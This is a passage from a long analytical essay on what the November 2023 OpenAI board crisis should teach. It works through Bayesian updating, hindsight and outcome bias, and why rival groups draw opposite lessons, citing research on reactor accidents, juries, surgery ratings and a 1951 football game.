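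The two small changes come from treating every reactor since the 1950s as the same, so one new accident barely alters an estimate based on decades of experience. If reactors have improved, much of that experience is out of date, and an accident at a modern plant is more surprising. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the fourth model because their tests showed that accidents in nearby years are not independent. But an estimate that jumps 44-fold after one accident is a shaky basis for policy. Their results are most useful as a warning that the weight of one data point depends on the model. An analyst of AI boards must likewise decide how much weight to give a century of experience with ordinary company boards.

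### Opposite lessons from FTX and OpenAI

The blogger's most relevant evidence came from two corporate disasters linked to the effective altruism movement. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and he was convicted of fraud a year later. The OpenAI crisis followed within weeks of the conviction. According to the blogger, people took opposite lessons from the two disasters.

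| Subject | Lesson from FTX | Lesson from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicions about a chief executive | Speak up early, even without proof | Accuse nobody without proof |
| Boards | Companies need strong ones | Strong ones are dangerous |
| Publicity | Say nothing until a lawyer agrees | Tell your side at once |
| Conduct | Do what is right and avoid clever schemes | Learn to play company politics |

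A person who fully accepts each new lesson will swing from one mistake to the other. The blogger concluded that good judgement about such matters comes from looking at many cases without letting the most recent one dominate.

One reader agreed with the general point but replied that the list caricatured the criticisms people had made after FTX. This matters because short slogans contradict each other more easily than careful advice does. Most of these pairs stop conflicting once you specify when each piece of advice applies.

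A director can start asking questions on weak evidence, because a question can be withdrawn, but needs much stronger evidence to dismiss someone publicly. At OpenAI, Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, yet he had not checked several of the claims in his memo. Raising his concerns early and gathering proof would both have helped.

The lessons about boards from FTX and OpenAI are also consistent. FTX had no board capable of restraining its founder. OpenAI's board could not make its dismissal of Altman last, so that crisis is a poor example of a board that is too strong. The two cases suggest that a board needs both legal power and enough support to use it.

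Avoiding clever schemes doesn't rule out politics either. The fear after FTX was that people would excuse dishonesty if they expected a good result. Talking to senior staff and Microsoft before dismissing Altman would not have been dishonest, although it would have made him more likely to hear of the plan.

The conflict over publicity is harder to resolve. Bankman-Fried was facing prosecution, and his public statements could be used as evidence against him. OpenAI's directors needed the staff to believe them, but they also had legal reasons to be brief, and neither slogan would have helped them decide how much to say.

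A weakness of this reconciliation is that two cases always differ in dozens of ways, so anyone who looks for a condition that explains why opposite advice was right in each will find one. The conditions above are plausible because they are based on how accusations and boards work, but only further cases can test them.

### When a large change is reasonable

The blogger accepted that some events should change a person's beliefs a lot. These include events that expose a flaw in the person's whole picture of how something works, events the person thought almost impossible, and events that show how one particular individual behaves. The blogger's example of the last kind was a spouse who cheats at the first opportunity, since few people would respond by looking up the average rate of infidelity.

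The OpenAI crisis showed that control of the company depended not only on the nonprofit's directors but also on the staff, who could leave together, and Microsoft, which was ready to hire them. A common view of the company, based only on its bylaws, gave the directors the final say. The crisis therefore changes how one thinks about control at any AI company whose value depends on people who can leave. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque make a similar argument about Fukushima. Researchers had known since the 1980s that waves over ten metres high had struck the area, but the plant's operator and a regulator too close to the industry ignored this. Other plants may have the same weaknesses, so the accident provided information that a simple count of meltdowns leaves out.

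How unlikely the reversal seemed depended on what the observer already believed. Suppose an investor was 99 per cent sure that legal authority settles such disputes, and thought a reversal within a week had a 1 per cent chance if that was true. The investor gave the remaining 1 per cent to the theory that staff and investors settle them, under which a reversal had a 50 per cent chance. After the crisis, the investor should raise the probability of the second theory from 1 per cent to 0.005 / (0.0099 + 0.005), or about 34 per cent. This large change follows from the same rule that produced the small change in the pandemic example. The investor should still think the original theory is more likely than not.

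Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser call a risk "virgin" if people have neither experienced nor considered it, and "contemplated" if people recognise it although it has not yet happened. The reversal was a contemplated risk for a lawyer who had thought about what happens when a board and a workforce disagree. It was a virgin risk for an outsider who had assumed the company's structure worked as described, so the outsider had no prior estimate to adjust.

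The crisis also revealed how particular people behave. Observers learned a good deal about how OpenAI's staff would react if a board tried to remove Altman again, but much less about how staff would react at a company with a different chief executive. It is less clear what they learned about Altman's honesty, because the witnesses contradict one another. Three of the four directors who dismissed him left the board, so anything observers learned about those directors' judgement has little bearing on how OpenAI's present board would act.

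Several readers of the essay objected that it assumes everyone already has a reasonable estimate. The blogger had argued that people in Hollywood knew about sexual abuse in their industry before women publicly accused the producer Harvey Weinstein in 2017, so the accusations should not have changed their beliefs much. But the accusations were news to most of the public, who did not work in Hollywood, and it was reasonable for them to change their minds.

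OpenAI insiders such as Murati and Sutskever could learn little about Altman's character from his dismissal because they had worked with him for years. Outsiders knew him mainly from interviews, so it was reasonable for them to trust him less when they learned that his chief scientist and a majority of his board distrusted him. How much less they should trust him depends on how often senior colleagues of successful chief executives privately feel the same way, which few outsiders know. Outsiders could therefore be right to lower their trust in him but lower it too much.

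Outsiders also have more evidence than the outcome alone. Depositions, messages and a memo can support or weaken an explanation of the event in ways that adding one more case to a Beta distribution doesn't capture.

### Why an extreme result can be weak evidence

A worse failure does not always reveal more about the people responsible. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this in 2012, though they were mainly concerned with success, and they summarise the idea in a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*. In some settings early luck leads to further success, as when people buy a product because others have bought it. An observer often does not know how strong this effect is. An extreme result suggests that it is strong, and therefore that the result is weak evidence of quality.

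To show how powerful these effects can be, Denrell and Liu cite an experiment in which Matthew Salganik and colleagues let eight separate groups of people download from the same 48 songs. When the website displayed popular songs prominently, a song with middling independent ratings became the most popular in one group because it happened to do well early on.

A made-up example shows how the same reasoning applies to failure. Suppose half of all boards prepare well for a dismissal and half prepare badly. Suppose also that half of boards work in calm companies, where employees make up their minds separately, and half in companies where opposition grows as employees influence each other. The figures are the chances of each kind of defeat.

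| Board and company | Narrow defeat | Rout |
|---|---|---|
| Well prepared, calm | 19% | 1% |
| Badly prepared, calm | 48% | 2% |
| Well prepared, snowballing | 10% | 30% |
| Badly prepared, snowballing | 10% | 35% |

If a board loses narrowly, the chance that it prepared badly is (48 + 10) / (48 + 10 + 19 + 10), or 67 per cent. If it suffers a rout, the chance is (2 + 35) / (2 + 35 + 1 + 30), or 54 per cent. The chance is lower after a rout because a rout almost certainly results from snowballing, which overwhelms well-prepared boards nearly as often as badly prepared ones.

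Support for the OpenAI staff letter seems to have snowballed. Each signature made it safer for the next person to sign and more uncomfortable to hold out, and Microsoft's offer meant that signing carried little risk. Nearly all the employees signed, but this is weaker evidence about the directors than it appears, because some may have signed without examining the directors' reasons and finding them inadequate. This doesn't affect other evidence that the directors prepared badly, such as Sutskever's admission that the process was rushed.

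Denrell and Liu note that their 2012 model does not apply when observers already know how strong the reinforcing effect is. In the example, someone who knew from the start that opposition would snowball would put the chance of bad preparation at 50 per cent after a narrow defeat and 54 per cent after a rout. The rout is then a slightly worse sign, as common sense suggests, but neither result is strong evidence about the preparation.

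There is some evidence of the same pattern in real failures. In *Inference from Extreme Failure in Organizations*, Maslach, Liu and Denrell compared Formula One drivers' positions in Saturday's session, their measure of skill, with their results in Sunday's race, across 405 races between 1996 and 2012. The drivers who finished last on Sunday were not the least skilled on average, yet they were the most likely to lose their jobs, except at high-status teams. In related experiments, people could learn that an extreme failure did not indicate poor skill, but they were willing to hire the poor performers only after the researchers primed them to feel powerful. Maslach and colleagues think people who understand the statistics may still go along with the usual judgement because they expect everyone else to blame the person who failed. A company director who privately thinks the OpenAI board was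 unlucky has a similar reason to keep quiet.

### Beliefs and opportunities to act

The blogger's own main reservation was that dramatic events matter more for coordination than for belief. Many people may want a reform but not know whether others do, and nobody wants to start a campaign that fails. A public scandal shows everyone that everyone else has noticed the problem. On this account, the accusations against Weinstein started a movement because people who already opposed sexual abuse could suddenly count on one another's support, even if they had learned nothing new.

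Spaceflight also shows how much the outcome affects the response. Foam broke off the fuel tank during a flight of the shuttle Atlantis in 2002 and again during Columbia's last flight a few months later. Atlantis returned safely and NASA carried on, while the loss of Columbia led to a long investigation. A study of more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, reported in the magazine strategy+business, found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail afterwards than those without. So a strong reaction to failure can be worthwhile even if the danger was visible earlier. But rocket engineers had 426 failures to learn from and could test their repairs on the next launch.

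Someone who already thought in October 2023 that AI companies' boards were poorly informed had good reason to press for changes that winter, when directors and legislators were paying attention. They could do so without believing that the crisis had proved them right. But attention peaks while the evidence is still thin. OpenAI's new board announced its whistleblower hotline in March 2024, more than a year before Sutskever gave his deposition. A hotline is useful whether or not Altman deceived anyone, so the board lost little by acting early. Abolishing nonprofit control because of the crisis would have depended much more on one explanation of it being correct.

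## How does knowing the outcome distort judgement?

Everyone who judges OpenAI's directors today knows that they lost, but the directors did not know they would lose when they dismissed Altman. Knowing the outcome can distort judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable than it was, so an observer concludes that anyone could have foreseen the staff revolt. Outcome bias makes a decision look worse because it turned out badly, even if the observer estimates the odds correctly. The two biases often occur together, but a better estimate of the odds corrects only hindsight bias.

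### Predicting a war that is already over

The standard experiment on hindsight bias is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men but fought bravely in mountains that suited them, and the British officers learned caution only after several defeats. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

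One group read nothing about how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence stating one of the endings as fact, so three of those groups believed something false.

| Ending | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate after reading that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
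| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The reported ending seemed more probable in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also affected which facts students thought were relevant. On a seven-point scale, those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

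These students might have learned something about the war from its ending. Fischhoff therefore asked a new group to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points. Another group guessed the answers of students elsewhere who didn't know the ending, and their guesses were off by 8.7 points. Anyone who asks what OpenAI's directors should have expected faces much the same task as this last group.

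Later researchers have found a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35, so the two results are close. If estimates follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 per cent of those who don't.

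Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, also lists two failed replications, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025). Much more evidence supports hindsight bias, but these failures are a reason not to assume that every critic of the OpenAI board is biased.

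### Judging a surgeon by a death

An experimenter who wants to isolate outcome bias has to tell participants the odds, so that the result cannot change their estimate of them. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this with medical decisions in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

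Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still showed the bias.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than they did. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

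The original medical experiment had only twenty students, who rated both versions of each case and could remember their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, compared separate groups, and found the bias again.

### The same flood, before and after

Courts face both biases whenever they decide whether someone took reasonable care. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 students a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice and debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood unless an operator was there to raise it. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood about $1 million, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. American courts often use this reasoning, which comes from Judge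 Learned Hand. Under his test, a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

Some students acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 24 per cent of them chose to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after a flood. They heard the same testimony, and 57.7 per cent of them found the city liable for not hiring one.

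A third group heard the judge warn that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of ways the event might have gone differently. These instructions made almost no difference, and 56 per cent still found the city liable.

Each group had only about 25 people, and a trial encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the jurors also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability, and that real defendants face a trial anyway.

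### Why the past looks inevitable

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews the causes of the bias, which include memory, explanation and motive. When people learn an outcome, they remember facts that fit it more easily than facts that don't. After the OpenAI staff letter, an observer readily recalls that Altman was popular and that employees had a financial stake in the company, but may forget that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough (Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues, *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*). On 17 November, that disagreement might have suggested that the staff would split.

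People also build a causal story, and the better the story, the stronger the bias. Even a surprising outcome can produce a strong bias once someone finds an explanation that removes the surprise. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can see that many causes might lead to many different futures, but when they look back they focus on the one that happened and forget the role of chance.

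Even imagining how events could have gone differently can make the outcome seem more inevitable. An observer who believes that "if the directors had explained themselves, the staff would have stayed calm" has a single satisfying cause for the revolt, and may conclude that it was certain once the directors kept quiet.

The last cause is motive. People want the world to be predictable, and they want to look good. Bystanders can look good by claiming they knew all along, while those in charge have a reason to say nobody could have known. Sutskever's testimony that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly fits this pattern, because it protects him from the charge of ignoring an obvious danger. The directors' announcement is better evidence of what they expected, since they wrote of "a seamless transition" before the revolt began. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought motives matter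 less than memory and reasoning.

### What reduces the bias

Warnings also fail outside the courtroom. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which researchers told people about the bias, urged them to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers, all without success. Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. According to Roese and Vohs, the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more tightly, found no relation.

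The method with the best record of reducing hindsight bias is to consider the opposite, which means explaining how a different outcome could have come about. Hal Arkes and colleagues gave physicians a patient's symptoms, several possible diagnoses and the correct answer. Physicians who had to give a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. In the successful studies, people had to state their reasons. The jurors in the flood experiment only had to think about alternatives, which Kamin and Rachlinski suggest was not enough.

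Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave 79 students the passage about the Gurkhas. Students who did not know the outcome gave the side they rated a 48 per cent chance of winning, and students who read that this side had won gave it 58 per cent. Those who also listed two ways the other side could have won gave 54 per cent, but those asked for ten gave 68 per cent. They found the task hard and apparently concluded that there were few ways the war could have ended differently. The fall from 58 to 54 per cent could easily be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that asking for ten alternatives does harm than that asking for two helps.

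*Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003) reports that asking people for twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently increased hindsight bias, unless they blamed the difficulty of thinking of so many on their own ignorance. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives.

### When an outcome is real evidence

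In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that much of this supposed bias is good reasoning. Hedden gives two reasons why learning an outcome can justify raising one's estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to it. First, an outsider seldom knows everything the decision-maker knew. Evidence points to the truth more often than not, so the outcome suggests that some of the missing evidence pointed to it. Second, even an outsider who has all the evidence may be unsure how to interpret it, and the outcome helps show which interpretation was right.

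The flood experiment can illustrate the second reason. Two of the most common estimates of the yearly chance of a flood were 5 and 15 per cent. Suppose a juror thinks these two figures are equally likely to be right, for an overall estimate of 10 per cent. A flood is three times as probable if the higher figure is right, so after a flood the juror should give that figure a 75 per cent chance of being right. The juror's overall estimate then correctly rises to 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5, or 12.5 per cent, which is above the threshold for negligence.

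But a city official with the same doubts would have been right to say 10 per cent before the flood. Knowing the outcome can help us understand what the evidence supported, but that doesn't make it fair to blame someone who had to interpret the evidence before the outcome was known. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, says courts handle information about outcomes "in a scattershot fashion".

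Hedden does not defend every change of mind. People can raise their estimates too far, or raise them because they want the world to seem orderly or want to think better of themselves. Someone who already knows the exact odds has no reason to change their estimate, so Hedden's argument does not support the people who thought less of a gambler because he lost on a fair roulette wheel.

### Should the directors have foreseen the revolt?

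A fair answer has to begin with the evidence that the directors had, or could have obtained, when they dismissed Altman.

| Subject | Known or knowable on 17 November | Known only later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | They had a financial stake and a popular chief executive, but they disagreed about safety. | More than 700 of about 770 would threaten to leave. |
| Murati | She had supplied much of the material against Altman. | She would work for his return and sign the staff letter first. |
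| Microsoft | It had invested $13 billion and had no vote on the board. | It would hire Altman and, as Fortune (2024) reports, offer to match the pay of staff who followed him. |
| Brockman | He was about to lose his board seat. | He would resign within hours. |
| The announcement | It accused Altman of poor candour and gave no example. | Murati would press the directors for a fuller justification. |

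The week could plausibly have gone two other ways. Microsoft could have stayed neutral, leaving the staff with no employer ready to hire them as a group. Or the directors could have given the staff one documented example of dishonesty on the first evening, and the employees who already worried about safety might have supported the board. So a nearly unanimous revolt was far from certain on 17 November.

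Hedden's argument, however, implies that the revolt should make outsiders think the danger was somewhat more visible to the directors, since outsiders don't know everything the directors had seen of the staff's loyalty to Altman. They should revise their view only slightly, because each signature on the letter probably encouraged others, and loyalties that looked ordinary on the Friday could have produced the same letter by Monday.

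It would therefore have been reasonable for the directors to think a revolt on that scale unlikely, but not to rule it out. They were removing a popular chief executive without warning, at a company whose value depended on people who could leave. By Learned Hand's reasoning, even a small chance of losing control of OpenAI justified precautions that took little effort. The directors could have prepared a fuller explanation for the staff, made sure that Murati would defend the decision, and worked out what to say when Microsoft called. Their failure to consult the staff widely is easier to defend, because doing so could have alerted Altman.

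A critic who faults the board for thin preparation can check for outcome bias by imagining that the staff had complained and gone back to work. The preparation would have been just as thin, so anyone who would then have praised the board's speed and secrecy is judging the result. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2023), the staff wrote that the directors' conduct showed "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They wrote this after a weekend of turmoil, when the result was already affecting everyone's view of the decision.

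The outcome was bad by the overseer's standard, and the directors prepared poorly even given what they knew that Friday. They may still have been right to want Altman gone, and the revolt is weak evidence either way.

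## Why do groups draw opposite lessons from the same event?

People who all know how the OpenAI crisis ended still disagree about its lessons. At least five interpretations have had prominent supporters, and some of the reforms those supporters want are close to opposites. Hindsight bias cannot explain this disagreement, because it pushes everyone who knows an outcome in the same direction.

### Five readings of the crisis

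Two of the directors who dismissed Altman blame commercial pressure. In their Economist article, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) write that they joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could be a blueprint for other developers. They came to believe that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", so governments must begin building effective regulation now. They argue that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. But the directors prepared poorly, so the failure is weaker evidence about the structure.

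Outside observers reached the same conclusion. In *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), Rumman Chowdhury argued that companies cannot police themselves and that governments and nonprofits need help policing them. *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, makes a angrier version of the argument, attributing the board's defeat to "a conspiracy of extremely rich people".

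Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, blames the directors' incompetence. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his testimony at the 2026 trial that nobody warned him of the dismissal and that he could not get clear answers from the directors afterwards. He thought one of them should have contacted Microsoft first because it was OpenAI's largest investor. On this view, the lesson is to appoint experienced directors who consult the company's main partners. Sutskever, who was on the board, also called it inexperienced. The advice about consulting partners suits Microsoft, however. OpenAI's structure gave investors no vote on who ran the company, and requiring the board to call its largest investor before dismissing anyone would partly give that investor one.

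A third group blames effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long warned that AI could be catastrophic. Vinod Khosla, whose firm invests in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' misapplied "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors and nearly free tutors for everyone. He wants boards to back founders, because "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* attributes the ideology, in varying degrees, to every director who took part in the firing.

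Garrison Lovely disputes this in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. Toner and McCauley did have deep ties to the movement, he writes, and OpenAI was wrong to tell reporters that none of its directors were effective altruists. But the evidence tying D'Angelo to the movement was thin, and worrying about AI did not make Sutskever a member any more than it made Alan Turing one. Two of the four who dismissed Altman had also co-founded companies worth billions, which makes it hard to blame the dismissal entirely on unworldly idealists.

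The fourth reading, which Toner gave in her testimony, is that the problem was Altman's lack of honesty. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his denial. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, had already written to The Economist that they found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. If Toner is right, boards need to choose chief executives more carefully and have sources of information that the chief executive does not control.

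Toner therefore holds two of the five readings. They are compatible but call for different remedies. Replacing the chief executive solves the problem if the cause is his dishonesty, but not if the cause is the profit motive, because his successor will face the same temptations.

In *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, the business adviser Ram Charan focuses on the employees' victory. He could not recall another case in which employees with rare skills had claimed power over the board of a multibillion-dollar company and got it. OpenAI had no factories or shops, so its staff could destroy it by leaving. He expects employees in other industries to claim similar power. He advises companies to settle disputes with key people early, avoid surprising anyone, and choose directors for humility as well as expertise. He also thinks outsiders will probably never know the whole truth about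 what happened.

Toner and Charan could both be right, because she explains why the directors acted and he explains why they lost. The lessons are harder to reconcile. Khosla wants boards to trust founders, while Toner and McCauley want the law to restrain the companies that founders run.

Each camp can also find support in the same facts. Obsolete notes that the dismissal disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave.

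| Reading | What its supporters can see in the staff letter |
|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Employees with shares to sell sided with investors. |
| Botched process | The directors had not explained themselves even to their own staff. |
| Ideology | The people building the technology rejected the directors' beliefs about it. |
| One man's honesty | A persuasive chief executive could turn a company against its overseers. |
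| Staff power | Experts who can leave together can overrule a board. |

A fact that fits all five readings does little to help anyone choose between them, yet a supporter of any one reading can feel confirmed by the letter.

### Seeing different things in the same film

In November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough game of American football. Princeton's star player left with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player later broke a leg. A week after the game, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril surveyed students at both universities for *They Saw a Game* (1954). Among Princeton students, 86 per cent said Dartmouth had started the rough play. Only 36 per cent of Dartmouth students agreed, and 53 per cent of them said both teams had.

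Hastorf and Cantril then showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, and asked them to mark every breach of the rules. Both groups saw Princeton's players commit a little over four on average. But the Princeton students counted 9.8 by Dartmouth's players, while the Dartmouth students counted 4.3.

No neutral group watched the film, so the experiment does not show which side misjudged the game. Dartmouth may really have played twice as dirty. The students had also spent a week reading and talking about the game on their own campuses, and may have learned there what to look for.

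Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) avoided part of this problem in *They Saw a Protest* by changing what people thought they were watching. They showed 202 American adults a video of police breaking up a demonstration. They told half that the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and the rest that they were opposing the ban on openly gay soldiers outside a military recruitment centre. Everyone then judged, as a juror might, whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened people or had only tried to persuade them.

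People with egalitarian and individualist values were more likely to see obstruction at the clinic and lawful protest at the recruitment centre. People who valued hierarchy and community tended to see the reverse. Each person heard one of the two stories at random, so differences between the two groups cannot by themselves explain why people with the same values saw different things.

The video was ambiguous, and dividing 202 people by both their values and the story they were told leaves small groups. In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a deeper objection to experiments of this kind, which is that people with different politics also have different prior beliefs. Someone who thinks anti-abortion protesters often block doorways may see a blocked doorway in blurry footage because of that belief, without any wish to help their own side.

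People could also draw opposite lessons from the remark Sutskever attributed to Toner, that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. Khosla's supporters can take it as proof of fanaticism, while someone who thinks the directors' duty was to humanity, and that a nonprofit should close rather than betray its purpose, can take it as a simple description of the directors' job.

### Finding fault with the other side's evidence

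Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) tested what happens when supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same research. They recruited 24 Stanford students from each side. Each student read about two made-up studies of whether the penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted it, and the other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states with different laws. Some students read that the first study found deterrence and the second did not, while the rest read the reverse.

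Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted, whichever method it used. After reading both, they reported holding their original opinions more strongly.

Lord and colleagues accepted that it can be sensible to doubt a surprising result, since a study that contradicts everything else one knows is more likely to contain a mistake. They criticized the students for then treating the comparison as new support for the same opinion that had led them to mark down the unwelcome study.

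The claim that mixed evidence drives people's views further apart has not held up well. The students had only reported that their views hardened. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) found much less sign of hardening when they compared people's ratings from before and after they saw the evidence. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three much larger survey experiments and found no evidence that unwelcome information makes people hold their views more strongly. It is better established that people criticise unwelcome evidence more harshly. A critic of OpenAI's old board who reads Sutskever's deposition may therefore examine the parts that favour Altman's opponents far more severely than the rest, but those parts probably won't make the critic angrier at those opponents.

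Experts do this too, as Philip Tetlock (1999) found in *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. Tetlock asked specialists about counterfactuals, such as whether Soviet communism would have been gentler if the party had removed Stalin in the 1920s. Conservatives, who tended to think the system itself produced the terror, mostly rejected the idea, while those further left found it more plausible. Tetlock then described imaginary discoveries in the Soviet archives that supported one answer or the other, and the specialists found more fault with the research when its conclusion contradicted their views.

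In other studies, Tetlock followed up on failed forecasts and found that many of the forecasters had kept most of their confidence. They argued that they had almost been right, that the event would still come, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Tetlock acknowledges that any of these can be true, but the forecasters seldom asked whether luck had played an equal part in their successes.

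Each reading of the OpenAI crisis depends on a counterfactual that nobody can check directly. People who blame the process have to believe that a better explanation on the first evening might have kept the staff calm, while those who blame commercial pressure have to believe that financial interests would have decided the outcome anyway.

### Disagreeing without being biased

People can disagree about OpenAI without being biased. Trusting different sources can be enough to make two careful people diverge on the same evidence.

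Suppose the former directors of a company say that its chief executive lied to them, and a law firm that their successors hired reports that he did not. Two observers start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that he lied. Each trusts a different source, and thinks it would reach its conclusion 80 per cent of the time if that conclusion were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Each thinks the other source is mostly protecting itself, and would reach its conclusion 50 per cent of the time if that conclusion were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false, a ratio of 1.25.

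| Observer | Odds that he lied, after both reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the former directors | 1 × 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 | 76% |
| Trusts the law firm | 1 × 1.25 ÷ 4 = 0.31 | 24% |

Both observers have read everything and done the sums correctly. If each source then produced a second, independent report with the same finding, the observers would move to 91 and 9 per cent. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) shows more generally that people with different background beliefs can rationally move in opposite directions on the same evidence.

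This defence works only if the observers have a good reason to trust their source. If one of them believes the former directors *because* she already thinks the chief executive is a liar, she counts her suspicion twice, once in her prior and again in the weight she gives their report. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008) made a related point about the death penalty experiment. A person who looks harder for flaws in unwelcome studies will find more of them, and the flaws are real, but she should remember that she did not look as hard at the studies she welcomed.

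Asking someone on the other side of the OpenAI argument why they believe Toner, or WilmerHale, is often more useful than asking what they think of the dismissal. Evidence should also carry weight with both camps when the witness had a reason to withhold it. One example is Sutskever's admission that he had not checked parts of his own memo, although his other interests complicate it.

### Competing to define a crisis

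Many people who explain a crisis in public also want something from it. *Revisiting the study of policy failures* treats "success" and "failure" as labels that interested parties apply to a policy and argue over, often before anyone has formally evaluated it.

In *Crisis exploitation* (2009), Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell describe three ways people present the same event. Some present it as an unfortunate incident that calls for no great change, others as a threat to arrangements worth defending, and others as an opportunity to expose what was wrong with those arrangements. These groups argue over how serious the event was, then over who is to blame and which policies must change. The paper compares fifteen crises and finds that office-holders tended to survive better when the cause seemed to lie outside their control and when an expert commission investigated, though fifteen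 varied cases can only suggest such a pattern.

Their categories fit OpenAI fairly well. Taylor and Summers presented the crisis as an incident that was over, and regretted that Toner kept returning to matters WilmerHale had examined. Khosla saw a threat to the progress of AI. Toner and McCauley saw an opportunity to argue for regulation. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), the contest continued at the 2026 trial, where Musk cast himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission and Altman described him as wanting control of the company.

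The proposed reforms rarely apply to the people proposing them. Former directors want governments to act, and investors want better-behaved directors. This doesn't make any of them wrong, but it does make the number of influential people who repeat a lesson a poor guide to whether it is valid.

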